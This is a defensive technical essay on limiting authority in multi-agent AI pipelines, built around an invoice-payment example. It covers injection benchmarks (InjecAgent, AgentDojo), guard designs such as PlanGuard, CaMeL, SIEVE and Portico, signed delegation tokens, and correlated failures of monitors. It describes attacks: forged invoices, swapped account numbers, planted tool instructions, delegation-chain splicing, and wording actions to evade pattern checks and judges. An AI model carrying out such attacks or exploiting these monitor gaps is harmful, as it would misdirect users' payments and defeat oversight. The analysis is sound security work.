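It is hard to decide how much authority to remove, because a restriction that suits one agent can block a later one. Suppose the orchestrator asks the invoice reader to extract payees and amounts, leaves it its reading tools, and sets drafting and paying to "never". The reader passes its results to the reviewer, which passes the batch to the payment agent. If the policy passes along with them, the payment agent inherits "never" for both actions. It cannot draft the batch, and it cannot release the payment even if the user approves, because approval does not lift a "never" rule.

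One way to avoid this would be to leave the reader with authority it doesn't need, so that later agents can inherit it. It would be better for the orchestrator to give the payment agent its authority directly.

### What each design stopped

The researchers ran the eight multi-agent arrangements with no check, with the policy from the original request and with the passed-down policy.

| Models | Unauthorised actions: no check | Original request | Passed down | Tasks completed: no check | Original request | Passed down |
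|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 94.7% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 57.9% |

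The passed-down policy eliminated unauthorised actions in every configuration except Gemini's, where 0.2% remained. But it also blocked between 7.1% and 54.5% of the calls the tasks required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The policy from the original request blocked at most 3.5% of required calls, and completion fell by at most 4.5 points.

Most of the violations that remained under the original-request design occurred because no user took part in the test and the software automatically approved every request for confirmation. When the researchers replayed the records with every confirmation refused, unauthorised actions fell to between zero and 0.1%. Completion fell by at most a further 1.1 points in five configurations and by 5.8 points for Sol. A real user would approve some requests and refuse others, and the replay could not show whether agents would find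 another way to finish after a refusal.

The check triggered confirmation requests on only 1.1% to 2.7% of calls, or about one call in a run of 50. A person could read that few carefully, but the experiment did not test whether people would make the right decision.

These designs reduced violations both by blocking calls and by adding policy information to the agents' instructions, which probably reminded the agents of limits that the handoffs had dropped. Sol's rate of lost constraints fell from 44.7% to about 1% with the original-request design. With the passed-down design, agents attempted at most six reserved actions in any configuration. These figures therefore don't show how much either design would reduce violations by blocking calls alone.

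The original-request design added 6.6% to 19.3% to the tokens used by the working agents, compared with 16.2% to 42.0% for the passed-down design. Tokens are the units of text that models process and providers charge for. With the original-request design, the average running time rose from about 75 seconds to 190 for Nano but did not increase for DeepSeek.

These results come from requests that stated their limits. In the coding study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, most out-of-scope actions broke limits that the request never mentioned, and a policy based on such a request could omit those limits too. The limits in the MasDrift tasks were also fixed. If a user later writes "leave Acme out of the batch", the system has to update the stored policy from that message, so the "original request" needs to include everything the user has said through an authenticated channel.

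### Is passing authority down the problem?

Under the verdict rule, if every handoff copies the policy unchanged, the two designs give the same verdict on every call. Narrowing the policy can only raise the scores, so as long as the scope check is consistent, the passed-down design never allows a call that the original policy would block. The extra blocks on required work therefore come from narrowing the policy, not from passing it down the chain.

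*MasDrift* concludes that checking the user's original request is more reliable than depending on a chain that loses constraints to preserve them. The evidence supports this for chains in which a language model decides what authority to remove. In the experiment, that model had to use the description of one subtask, without reading the user's request, to predict what every later agent would need. The experiment did not test chains in which ordinary code or a person who knew the workflow narrowed the authority.

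The passed-down design may have made the problem worse by keeping the strictest version of each rule when separate branches of work join. If one branch may only read invoices and another may only draft batches, the combined policy permits neither. An orchestrator can lend a subagent part of its authority and keep the rest, so passing authority down doesn't require this way of joining branches.

The experiment also left out the case where narrowing is most useful, a compromised agent. The original policy applies equally to every agent, so a compromised invoice reader could use the drafting tool to prepare a batch of false payments. The request calls for a batch, and the policy doesn't limit which agent may draft it. A reader with read-only permission could not draft the batch. The comparison therefore measured the drawbacks of narrowing but not the protection it provides.

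For the invoice chain, an operator could get some of this protection by writing a fixed list of tools for each role. The reader agent could open invoices, and only the payment agent could draft the batch or submit approved payments. Ordinary code would allow a call only if both the role's list and the policy from the user's request permitted it. This avoids asking a model to guess what later agents will need, but somebody has to keep the lists up to date, and *MasDrift* does not measure such a design. Signing the policy at each handoff can show that nobody widened the authority, but not that enough remains for the job.

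### Making a policy without reading the invoices

A policy derived from the original request is useful only if an attacker cannot influence it. The model that writes the policy must therefore not receive the documents, web pages and messages that the other agents read. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) tested a check based on this separation.

Their isolated planner reads only the user's request and the definitions of the available tools. From these it lists the actions that the request calls for, including their arguments. A separate agent does the work and may read outside material. The check compares each of that agent's proposed calls with the planner's list:

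1. If the tool and arguments match an entry exactly, the call goes ahead.
2. If the tool is not on the list, the check blocks the call.
3. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the difference matters. It might accept "lastweek" in place of "last_week", for example, but should reject a different folder to delete.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases of prompt injection. They ran both the agent and the check on DeepSeek-V3.2, and instructed the agent to obey any command in a tool's result so that the model's own resistance to injection would not hide the effect of the check. Attacks succeeded in 72.8% of cases without PlanGuard and in none with it.

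Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it wrongly blocked 27% of harmless actions in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the language model in the third step reduced these rates to about 1% and 3%, or 1.49% overall. The planner and the language model add two model calls. Gong and Deng hope to reduce this overhead by training smaller models for these jobs.

The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the benchmark uses 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals. An attack that needs a tool outside the user's task is easy to recognise from the tool's name. For example, if a user asks only for a summary of the invoices, PlanGuard can block any payment. But if the user did request a payment and an attacker changes the account number, the tool is the same, so the language model in the third step has to decide.

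That model also reads the working agent's stated reasoning. A misled agent could explain that the vendor had recently changed banks, and the model might accept this. Anthropic keeps such explanations from its classifier for this reason. Gong and Deng argue that attackers would struggle to fit persuasive instructions into a structured argument such as a date or an amount, but an attacker who wants to redirect a payment only needs to put a valid account number there.

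An attacker can influence the planner's list if anything the planner reads is untrustworthy, although Gong and Deng describe such influence as mathematically impossible. For example, a user might paste a supplier's email into the request, or a malicious tool could carry planted instructions in its description. The policy-writing model in *MasDrift* also reads the request and the tool descriptions, so it has the same weakness.

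CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), splits the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, a quarantined model that cannot call tools extracts it. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before a tool call, it checks whether the policy allows that call to use values from those sources.

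On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. In CaMeL, text on an invoice can supply a value to the program but cannot add a step to it. The value may still be false, but CaMeL reliably records that the account number came from the invoice, so a policy can block payment until the same number appears in a trusted vendor list. Someone has to write that policy, and the guarantee depends on how well it is written.

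### When the user lets a document decide

Some requests leave important details to a document that nobody has read yet. Gong and Deng give the example "Pay the bill in the email". Their planner can establish that the user wants to make a payment, but not the right amount or account. An agent could copy both exactly from a forged bill. Fei and colleagues proved that their own design has this limit.

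The policy can still limit what the document decides. For a bill, it could include the following rules:

| Detail the user left to the bill | What the policy could require |
|---|---|
| The amount | A match with the purchase order, or a limit the user has set |
| The account | The vendor's account in a list that the invoice reader cannot change |
| Whether the money is owed | A record that the goods or services arrived |
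| Any detail without a trusted source | The user's approval of the exact value |

These rules compare the bill with records from other sources, so a forged bill cannot pass just by being internally consistent. They require more preparation than a policy made from the request alone. If a new vendor has no purchase order and no verified account, the system has to ask someone.

A policy is harder to write when the actions depend on what a document says. Suppose a user says, "Follow the steps in the supplier's set-up guide." A planner that has not read the guide cannot list those steps. If it permits only reading, the agents cannot finish the job. If it permits every tool the guide might mention, whoever wrote the guide can act with the user's authority, much as the Tymshare user acted with the compiler's. CaMeL's privileged model has the same problem because it also plans without reading the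 guide.

A safer approach is to let the agents read the guide first and turn it into a list of proposed actions. The system then shows the user the exact calls, including any payments, deletions or changes to access rights. If the user approves them, the system can add them to the policy as part of the user's request, so the authority comes from the user rather than the guide. If a later page of the guide adds another step with outside effects, that step needs its own approval.

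The user in the invoice chain has already asked for this kind of pause by writing "Pay nothing until I approve," which delays the decision until the agents have read the invoices and the batch contains its final accounts and amounts. If the user had written "pay whatever the vendors have invoiced," a policy made from the request would have no approval step unless the operator added one. Without that step, the vendor list and the spending limits would have to catch the false invoice.

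## What do signed delegation tokens prove?

A policy made from the user's request works only if the service checking the action can read it, and a bank or supplier may have no access to the company's records. The company can instead write the user's terms into a token, a small piece of data with a digital signature. The agents carry the token to the receiving service, which checks it directly.

A valid signature shows who issued the terms and that nobody has altered them since. It does not show whether the issuer had been compromised, or whether the user wanted a particular payment that the terms allow.

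### One token on the invoice chain

Suppose the user approves a batch of 12 payments totalling £18,350 on a screen that no agent controls. The company's authorisation server, the program that issues its tokens, then signs one for the payment agent.

| Content of the token | Value | What the payment tool checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorisation server | The signature matches this server's key. |
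| Original party | The user | The user may pay from this account. |
| Current actor | The payment agent | The caller can prove that it is the payment agent. |
| Earlier actor | The orchestrator | Nothing. The tool only records it. |
| Recipient | The payment tool | The token is meant for this tool. |
| Permitted action | Pay the order with this hash | The order waiting at the tool has the same hash. |
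| Limit | 18,350 pounds | The total is no higher. |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after the approval | The time has not passed. |
| Single-use number | A long random number | No earlier payment used it. |

A compromised payment agent can't raise the limit or substitute another order, because any change to the token makes the signature invalid. The signature is also valid on a copy of the token, so the payment tool has to prevent reuse by keeping a list of the token numbers it has already accepted.

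The token does not list the invoice reader or the reviewer because they supplied data but never received authority to pay. It therefore does not show which agent extracted an account number.

### How the token comes to name the agents

OAuth is a widely used framework that lets an application act on someone's account without having their password. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, extends it so that a program can trade one token for another. This IETF specification, RFC 8693, could produce the record of actors above in three steps:

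1. The orchestrator sends the authorisation server a token that represents the user and another that identifies the orchestrator. The server returns a token for the user with the orchestrator as actor.
2. The orchestrator passes that token to the payment agent, which sends it to the server together with a token that identifies the payment agent.
3. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one, with the payment agent as the current actor and the orchestrator nested inside as an earlier one.

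```
"sub": "user",
"act": { "sub": "payment-agent",
         "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" } }
```

In a delegation token, `sub` (subject) names a party and `act` (actor) names whoever is acting for it. When deciding on access, a service must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Any earlier actors it lists are "informational only".

RFC 8693 does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one, and leaves that choice to the server's policy. It also defines no field for a spending limit or the hash of an order, so the server and the payment tool would have to agree on those fields themselves.

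### Shared tokens and missing names

An orchestrator can avoid these exchanges by giving every agent the same broad token. The invoice reader, which reads text from strangers, is then authorized to pay. If the payment tool relies on the token alone, it can't refuse the reader or record which agent made a payment. Revoking the token also stops every agent.

Issuing a fresh token to each agent avoids token sharing but can leave the agent out of the record. If a token names only the user, the service can't distinguish the agent from the user, which Jones calls impersonation. If the request contains no actor token, the server can issue only this kind of token.

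If a token names only the payment agent, the payment tool applies the agent's rights, whoever asked for the payment. An employee who is allowed to spend up to 1,000 pounds could get the agent to pay 18,350 pounds, much as the Tymshare user got the compiler to overwrite a file.

Even a complete record can be false. A February 2026 post to the IETF OAuth group's mailing list, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, describes how a compromised agent could combine tokens from unrelated jobs. Suppose a compromised orchestrator finds the payment agent's credential in a shared log and sends it to the server with the user's token. Both are genuine, so the server may issue a signed token that names the payment agent as acting for the user, although the payment agent took no part.

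The post rates this problem as critical for systems that rely on the record. The instruction to ignore earlier actors does not solve it, because the false entry can be the current actor. However, the attack needs either a stolen credential or a cooperating second agent, as well as a server that accepts the combination. The optional `may_act` field in the user's token can name who may become the actor. This would stop an unlisted agent, but not an attacker using a listed agent's stolen credential. The post also recommends that servers keep their own record of delegations and compare each request with it.

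Proposals to standardise such records are at an early stage. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, June 2026 draft) defines six formats, which differ in how much of the actor chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record actors across different kinds of token.

### How a macaroon prevents agents from removing restrictions

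Token exchange requires a call to the server at every handoff. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. The design uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

The service that will receive the token creates it from a secret key K and an identifier. Each restriction, or caveat, then changes the signature:

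s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "pay only vendors on the list")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "total at most 18,350 pounds")

The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature, s₂. An agent that holds it can add "expires at 15:00" by using s₂ as the key for the next signature. To remove the spending limit, the agent would need s₁, which isn't in the token and which it can't calculate from s₂. Adding "total at most 50,000 pounds" wouldn't raise the limit, because the service enforces every caveat, including the lower limit.

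When the token comes back, the service repeats the calculation from K and compares the final signature with the token's. It then checks each caveat against the request.

The restrictions bind only the agents that receive the restricted copy. If the orchestrator adds a spending limit before handing the token to the payment agent, the orchestrator still has the version without the limit. A compromised orchestrator can use that version itself or give it to another agent. The user's limits therefore have to be in the token before any agent receives it. A macaroon also doesn't record which agent added a caveat.

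Only the service that created a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the secret key K, and anyone with K can create any macaroon. If the bank creates the token, the payment agent can read the caveats but can't confirm that the token is genuine. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage compared with public-key signatures, which anyone can check, and outline a public-key version that avoids it.

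Caveats can also require fresh proof from another service. In the invoice chain, the token could enforce "pay nothing until I approve" by requiring proof from the company's approval service that the user has approved this exact order. Until then, the payment agent would hold a genuine token that it couldn't use. The caveat would contain a new secret key in two encrypted copies, one for the approval service and one for the bank. After the user approves, the approval service would use the key to create a second macaroon as proof. The bank would decrypt its copy of the key and use it to check the proof.

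### An IETF draft on carrying intent

Most tokens carry permissions, but some designers also want them to carry the limits of the original request. Revision 03 of *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, lists threats and requirements for such a system but defines no token, message format or protocol. It is an individual draft by four Huawei employees, not an IETF standard.

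The draft observes that once software has turned a request into instructions, the original meaning may no longer be recoverable from them. The limits of the request therefore have to travel with the instructions, and different parties check them:

| Party | What it checks |
|---|---|
| The point where the request enters | Who made the request, whether they may make it and, for high-impact actions, whether the user consented |
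| A relay that only forwards messages | That nobody has altered the instructions |
| An agent that rewrites the task | That the new task stays within the user's limits, which it may narrow but not widen |
| The service that carries out the action | That the actual call stays within the limits |

Consent has to be checked at the start because later services can't determine which application sent the request or whether the user was present. The last service repeats the verification because an earlier agent may be compromised. This is still necessary when the connections between agents are encrypted, since a compromised agent receives the decrypted message and can change it before sending it on.

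Jiang and colleagues also distinguish two signs that the actions have departed from the intent. An action may break a recorded limit, such as a payment above the maximum, or the record may lack an expected check, such as an approval before a payment. An audit that looks only for broken limits would miss the unapproved batch.

The hard part is writing the limits in a form that a program can compare with a payment. The draft does not specify how to do this, and the policies that language models wrote in *MasDrift* show how difficult it can be.

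### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a more concrete design for agents that shop. Google announced it in September 2025 and later transferred it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, as Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains. The specification is at version 0.2, and two FIDO groups are still working to standardise it.

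AP2's *Agent Authorization* calls the signed terms a mandate. The agent drafts the terms, then a "trusted surface" shows them to the user and obtains consent. This surface is a screen run by ordinary software, not a language model. A closed mandate covers one specific transaction. An open mandate lets the agent complete a purchase within set limits while the user is away.

An open mandate also contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate with the matching private key and presents both mandates. The receiving party verifies the signatures, confirms that the purchase matches every value the user fixed, and checks it against each limit. If the receiving party doesn't recognise a limit, the check fails.

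Each purchase needs a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns the checks as follows and requires ordinary code to perform them:

| Party | What it verifies |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The checkout mandate covers the exact basket that the merchant signed, within any limits on items and merchants. |
| Credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, and the payment network where one is involved | The payment mandate is valid and the payment meets its limits. |
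| Merchant's payment processor | The payment credential is valid for this checkout. |

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the limits can cover the payee, the amount, the date, the number of repeat payments and the total budget. A budget works only if the verifier tracks what the agent has already spent.

A signed mandate can miss part of the user's intent, even though the documentation describes mandates as proof of it. In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. A standard limit can express the price but not closeness to the stage, so someone has to turn that preference into a list of acceptable tickets. The agent drafts the terms that the user signs, so a compromised agent could include poor seats that the user might not notice. The signatures do support the more modest claim in AP2's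 *Security and Privacy Considerations* that the limits bound the worst outcome even when the model chooses badly.

The agent must also not use one open mandate for several purchases at once. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject duplicates, but version 0.2 doesn't require them to. Part of the protection therefore depends on the software around an agent that may be compromised. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before it is signed with the agent's key. A payment service for the invoice chain should also reject duplicates.

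Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If a company used AP2 to pay its vendors, a mandate could bind the payment agent, but the protocol would not specify how the orchestrator passes authority to that agent. The vendors would also have to sign their invoices, as merchants sign baskets. Signed invoices would be useful on their own, because the payment tool could detect an account number that the invoice reader had changed.

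### When every token is valid

Suppose the user starts the invoice job at 9 a.m. To avoid interrupting the user later, the company's server issues a token that allows the payment agent to pay listed vendors up to £20,000 in total until 6 p.m. The user also writes, "Pay nothing until I approve," but that instruction is only in the conversation, not in the token.

At two o'clock, the invoice reader opens the invoice with the false statement of approval, which asks for 4,200 pounds for Acme, a listed vendor. The reviewer accepts the statement, and the payment agent presents its token:

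- The company's server signed the token, and nobody has altered it.
- The token names the right user and the right agent, and the agent proves that it holds the matching key.
- Acme's account is on the list, and the amount is below the limit.
- The token has not expired, and its number is unused.

The payment went out even though the user was going to reject the invoice because half the goods had arrived damaged. No attacker forged a token, stole a key or changed an account number. A longer record of actors would not have prevented the payment, because every agent in it had genuine authority.

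The server should have waited for the user's approval and then issued a token for the exact order, as in the first example. Such a token is much better evidence of intent because it records a decision about this payment rather than a whole category of payments. It still can't show that the facts on the approval screen were true. If the user had not yet heard about the damaged goods, they might have approved the payment and later regretted it.

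An attacker who controlled the server or held its key could also produce a valid signature, as happened with the forged approvals in Safin and colleagues' experiment. For this reason, AP2 requires any agent provider that signs mandates to keep its key where the agent can't access it.

### Authority that outlives its task

A user who learns about the damaged goods at one o'clock needs a way to cancel a token that lasts until six. This is difficult because the receiving service can check the token by itself. If the service checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will accept the cancelled token until six.

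Token exchange can make the problem worse. As Jones notes, an exchange does not closely link the old token to the new one, and whether cancelling the old token also cancels the new one depends on the system. Cancelling the orchestrator's token may therefore leave the payment agent's token working.

Short token lifetimes limit the damage, and an example token in RFC 8693 lasts one minute. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task. A macaroon can instead require fresh proof from a service that tracks cancellations, but then the payment depends on that service being available.

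Authority can also remain after a task is finished, without anyone deciding to keep it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, studies this problem in coding agents. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and needs brief access to a second. Most systems would leave the second file open to the agent for the rest of the session.

The paper's system, Portico, sits between the agent and its tools. A contract for the task lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later and which events end each grant. When the agent requests the second file, Portico checks the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, that kind of access and that grant. Once the tests pass, Portico removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any attempt to use it again. The agent can't extend or end a grant by saying it has finished,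 because Portico accepts only events from trusted sources, such as a test that Portico started.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them.

| Test | Portico | Without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later attempts to reread a file that succeeded | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Scripted attempts to write with an old handle that succeeded | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
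| A live model's attempts to change files or repositories or send data with an old handle that succeeded | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The difference follows almost directly from the design, since a system that never withdraws authority will still accept that authority later. The tests confirm that revocation works and that it did not reduce completion of these ten tasks. They don't show how often agents misuse old authority in practice, because the researchers prompted or scripted the attempts.

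Rejecting the old handle when the agent tries to use it seems to matter more than hiding it. A third version still showed the agent a broad set of options but checked handles the same way, and it also blocked all six of the live model's attempts. With the broad set, agents proposed more forbidden actions in one group of tests (84 compared with 67) but fewer in another (39 compared with 48).

Revocation can also keep agents from finishing their tasks. In additional runs on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with Portico and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or provided no way to renew it, and some agents did not ask for a new grant. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how much work it takes to write the contracts.

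For the invoice chain, permission to pay should begin when the user approves the order and end when the bank confirms the payment, not when the payment agent reports that it has finished. Immediately before sending the order, the payment tool should check with the authorisation server that the token is still valid. This adds little overhead, since it takes one lookup per batch, and it means that a cancellation at one o'clock can stop a payment at two.

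## How should several checks be combined, and what do they cost?

A payment in the invoice chain might have to pass a reviewing agent, a fixed rule, a token check and a person before the money moves. Each check can catch an attack that the others missed, but it can also block a payment the user wanted, and it adds delay and upkeep. An extra check helps most when it fails for different reasons than the existing ones.

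### When a second check adds protection

Suppose one check misses 15% of attacks, another misses 10%, and a payment goes out only if both allow it. The usual argument for layers, as in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), multiplies the miss rates:

0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%.

This is correct only if the checks fail independently. Now suppose that 10% of attacks corrupt evidence that both checks read, such as the invoice reader's summary, so that both miss them. If the original miss rates apply to the other 90%, the pair misses

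0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 11.35%,

or about 11.4%, more than seven times as many. A third check that reads the same summary and misses 10% lowers this only to 10.1%, and no number of such checks can bring it below 10%.

Even a weak second check does better if it has its own evidence. The first check misses 23.5% of all attacks: the 10% in which the summary is corrupted, plus 15% of the rest. Suppose the second check reads the user's approval record instead of the summary and misses 30% of attacks, whether or not the summary is corrupted. Together, the two checks miss 23.5% × 0.30, or about 7%. Separate evidence therefore matters more than the number of checks or their individual accuracy when evidence is corrupted.

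### Why similar checks miss the same attacks

Checks can also fail together because they work in the same way. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this with 560 actions that a check should block. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were four language models acting as judges. These are two of the pairs:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
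|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts the joint miss rate P into an equivalent number of independent checks,

n = ln P / ln g,

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The patterns and the judge were worth about 2.1 independent checks, but the two judges only about 1.3. Buying the second judge from another company hardly helped. A DeepSeek model paired with each of the four judges gave values between 1.26 and 1.43.

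Improving one check can also fail to improve the combination. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern check's misses by 20%, but they caught no action that any group of three judges had missed.

Some of this overlap is probably because some cases are hard for every check. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studied defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), attributes 71% of the association between failures to difficulty. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on how he measures difficulty. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that more capable models make more similar errors.

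Yang's patterns and judges all read the text of the proposed action, so the patterns were independent of the judges in method but not in evidence. A different method helps when a check misjudges accurate information, but not when the information is false or incomplete.

The near-perfect independence may not hold elsewhere either. The patterns missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set that included cloud and database work, which the patterns were not written for. Yang also did not test attackers who adapted to the checks, and someone who knows the patterns can word an action to avoid all of them.

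#### When a duplicate is still useful

A second judge can still help even if it uses the same evidence and method as the first. In Yang's test, adding one cut the share of attacks missed from 10.5% to 5.2%. Some errors are random, so a judge may miss an attack once and catch it the next time.

Suppose a judge misses the same 4% of attacks every time and another 6% by chance. Running it twice and blocking an action if either run flags it reduces missed attacks from 10% to about 4.4%. Further runs can remove most of the remaining random misses but never the 4%. A cheap second run is therefore reasonable protection against occasional oversights, such as a judge missing an honest agent's wrong file name. It will not catch the false approval on the invoice if both runs read the same false summary.

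Duplicating a deterministic rule does not help in this way.

### What false blocks cost

Adding checks that can each stop a call lowers the number of missed attacks but raises the number of wanted actions they block. In March 2026, Anthropic measured false blocks on 0.4% of real tool calls in Claude Code. If a task makes 200 calls and each has that risk independently, the chance of at least one false block is

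1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

With three such checks on every call, and independent errors, it rises to

1 − 0.996⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 91%.

Real rates can be much lower. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a denial, whether correct or not. Many sessions have fewer than 200 calls, many calls skip the classifier, and false blocks probably cluster in unusual tasks. Checking fewer calls also lowers the chance of a false block. If only five of the 200 calls have outside effects, running three checks on each of those five gives a 6% chance of a false block.

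The harm from a false block depends on what happens next. If the block ends the task, the 55% is the share of long tasks that fail. If the agent can try another way, most of that harm may be avoided. In the snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions that Trębacz and colleagues published, the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At three interruptions per 10,000 actions, a 200-action task has about a 6% chance of interrupting the user, compared with about 14 interruptions under manual approval.

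Weaker agents may recover less often from a block or tool error. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on airline and retail customer service and found that at most about a fifth of episodes with a block or tool error succeeded. But the agents succeeded in only 21.3% of episodes with neither problem, compared with 18.7% of those with only a block, so the blocks explain little of the failure. The design with planning and verification used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

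Retries also give an attacker more chances. If a judge misses an attack 10% of the time at random, an attacker who tries three times has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once. According to OpenAI, Codex therefore interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the system accepted the agent's third rejected proposal so that the episode could continue. This happened in only 28 episodes, but a payment system must never accept a rejected proposal this way.

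Asking a person to review every block takes their time and attention, and people examine requests less carefully as the number grows. Some runs have nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, when Claude Code runs unattended and reaches its limit on blocks, the action does not run but the agent continues with other work. A job may then finish without its most important step, so the final report has to list every blocked action.

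Escalating a doubtful action to a person protects the user only if somebody answers. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if escalations counted as catches, and 9.8% if they did not.

### Selective checking in SIEVE

A system can reduce both delay and false blocks by reserving slow checks for unclear cases. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and since revised) describes such a design.

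Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request and the tool descriptions into an "intent graph". Each point in the graph is an expected tool call, and the lines show which calls must come first. The graph also states where each argument should come from:

- a fixed value in the user's request, such as an amount of $50
- a named field in an earlier result, such as the account field of a vendor record
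- an earlier result as a whole, when the exact value is buried in free text

Ordinary code then compares each proposed call with the graph. If the call matches exactly one expected step and every argument has the expected value, it runs without another model call. If the call departs from the graph, or the code can't determine an expected value, SIEVE sends it to a second layer. There a language model judges whether the action is necessary for the task, and the system calculates a score:

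S = 0.7C + 0.1R + 0.1P + 0.1(1 − K).

C is the model's judgement of necessity, R is the similarity between the user's request and the agent's stated reason, P is the reliability of the source, and K is the risk of the tool. All range from 0 to 1. SIEVE allows the action if S is at least 0.8, blocks it if S is 0.5 or less, and asks the user otherwise.

#### Security, utility and cost

Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentDojo and on AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent has to work out its actions from documents and messages.

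| Measure | Without SIEVE | With SIEVE |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLure: successful attacks | 33.1% | 5.94% |
| AgentLure: harmless tasks completed | 100% | 97.5% |
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 11.99% | 0.34% |
| AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | 89.69% | 87.63% |

A stricter system, IPIGuard, allowed only 2.81% of AgentLure attacks but completed 42.5% of harmless tasks. The harmless-task percentages are consistent with a set of 40 tasks, so SIEVE's 97.5% probably means it failed one. When attacks were present, agents with SIEVE completed 43.8% of the tasks, so an attacker could still disrupt the work.

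To measure the saving, the researchers also ran a version that sent every monitored action to the second layer.

| Cost per harmless task | Every action judged | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer calls | 3.60 | 2.05 |
| Tokens | 20,154 | 17,837 |
| Time | 2.74 seconds | 2.07 seconds |

Both versions completed 97.5% of the tasks. The token saving is only 11.5%, because the agent's own work and building the graph use the same number of tokens either way.

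Choosing the right steps to check can matter more than checking many steps. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found this for the quality of code written by agents, not for privileged actions. Agents solved 76.6% of problems when the system verified 4% of steps, all near the end of the task, compared with 75.0% when it checked every fifth step.

#### Can an attacker reach the cheap route?

An attacker cannot send a call down SIEVE's fast path by writing a persuasive explanation, because the code there compares only steps and values. But the code accepts whatever value is in the expected field. If the graph takes the account number from an invoice that the attacker wrote, the false number matches and the payment runs without further judgement. The fast path is therefore safe only when its values come from trusted sources, such as a vendor list that the agents cannot change.

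The published tests do not show how often this would happen. In one, a model that knew the second layer's scoring rules rewrote the attacks, and their success rate rose from 5.94% to 7.5%. The model changed the attacks' wording but not their target actions or main arguments, so the test did not cover an attacker who tries to match the graph. The comparison with full checking covered only harmless tasks, so it does not show whether the fast path let through attacks that the second layer would have caught.

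The second layer is also too lenient for payments. SIEVE gives a money transfer the highest risk, K = 1, but this lowers the score by only 0.1. If the model rates the transfer as fully necessary, the payment can run without the user's approval as long as R and P add up to at least 1. R depends partly on a reason that a misled agent may have written. An operator could prevent this by requiring the user's approval for every payment, whatever the score.

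### Costs at each place

The table compares the places where a check can run. Every number comes from a measurement already described, and the other entries are inferences from how the check works. The measurements used different tasks and models, so small differences between rows mean little. The third column assumes the check's result is correct and only the payment tool can reach the bank.

| Place | What it sees | Compromises it survives | False blocks | Delay | Upkeep | Who maintains the policy |
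|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
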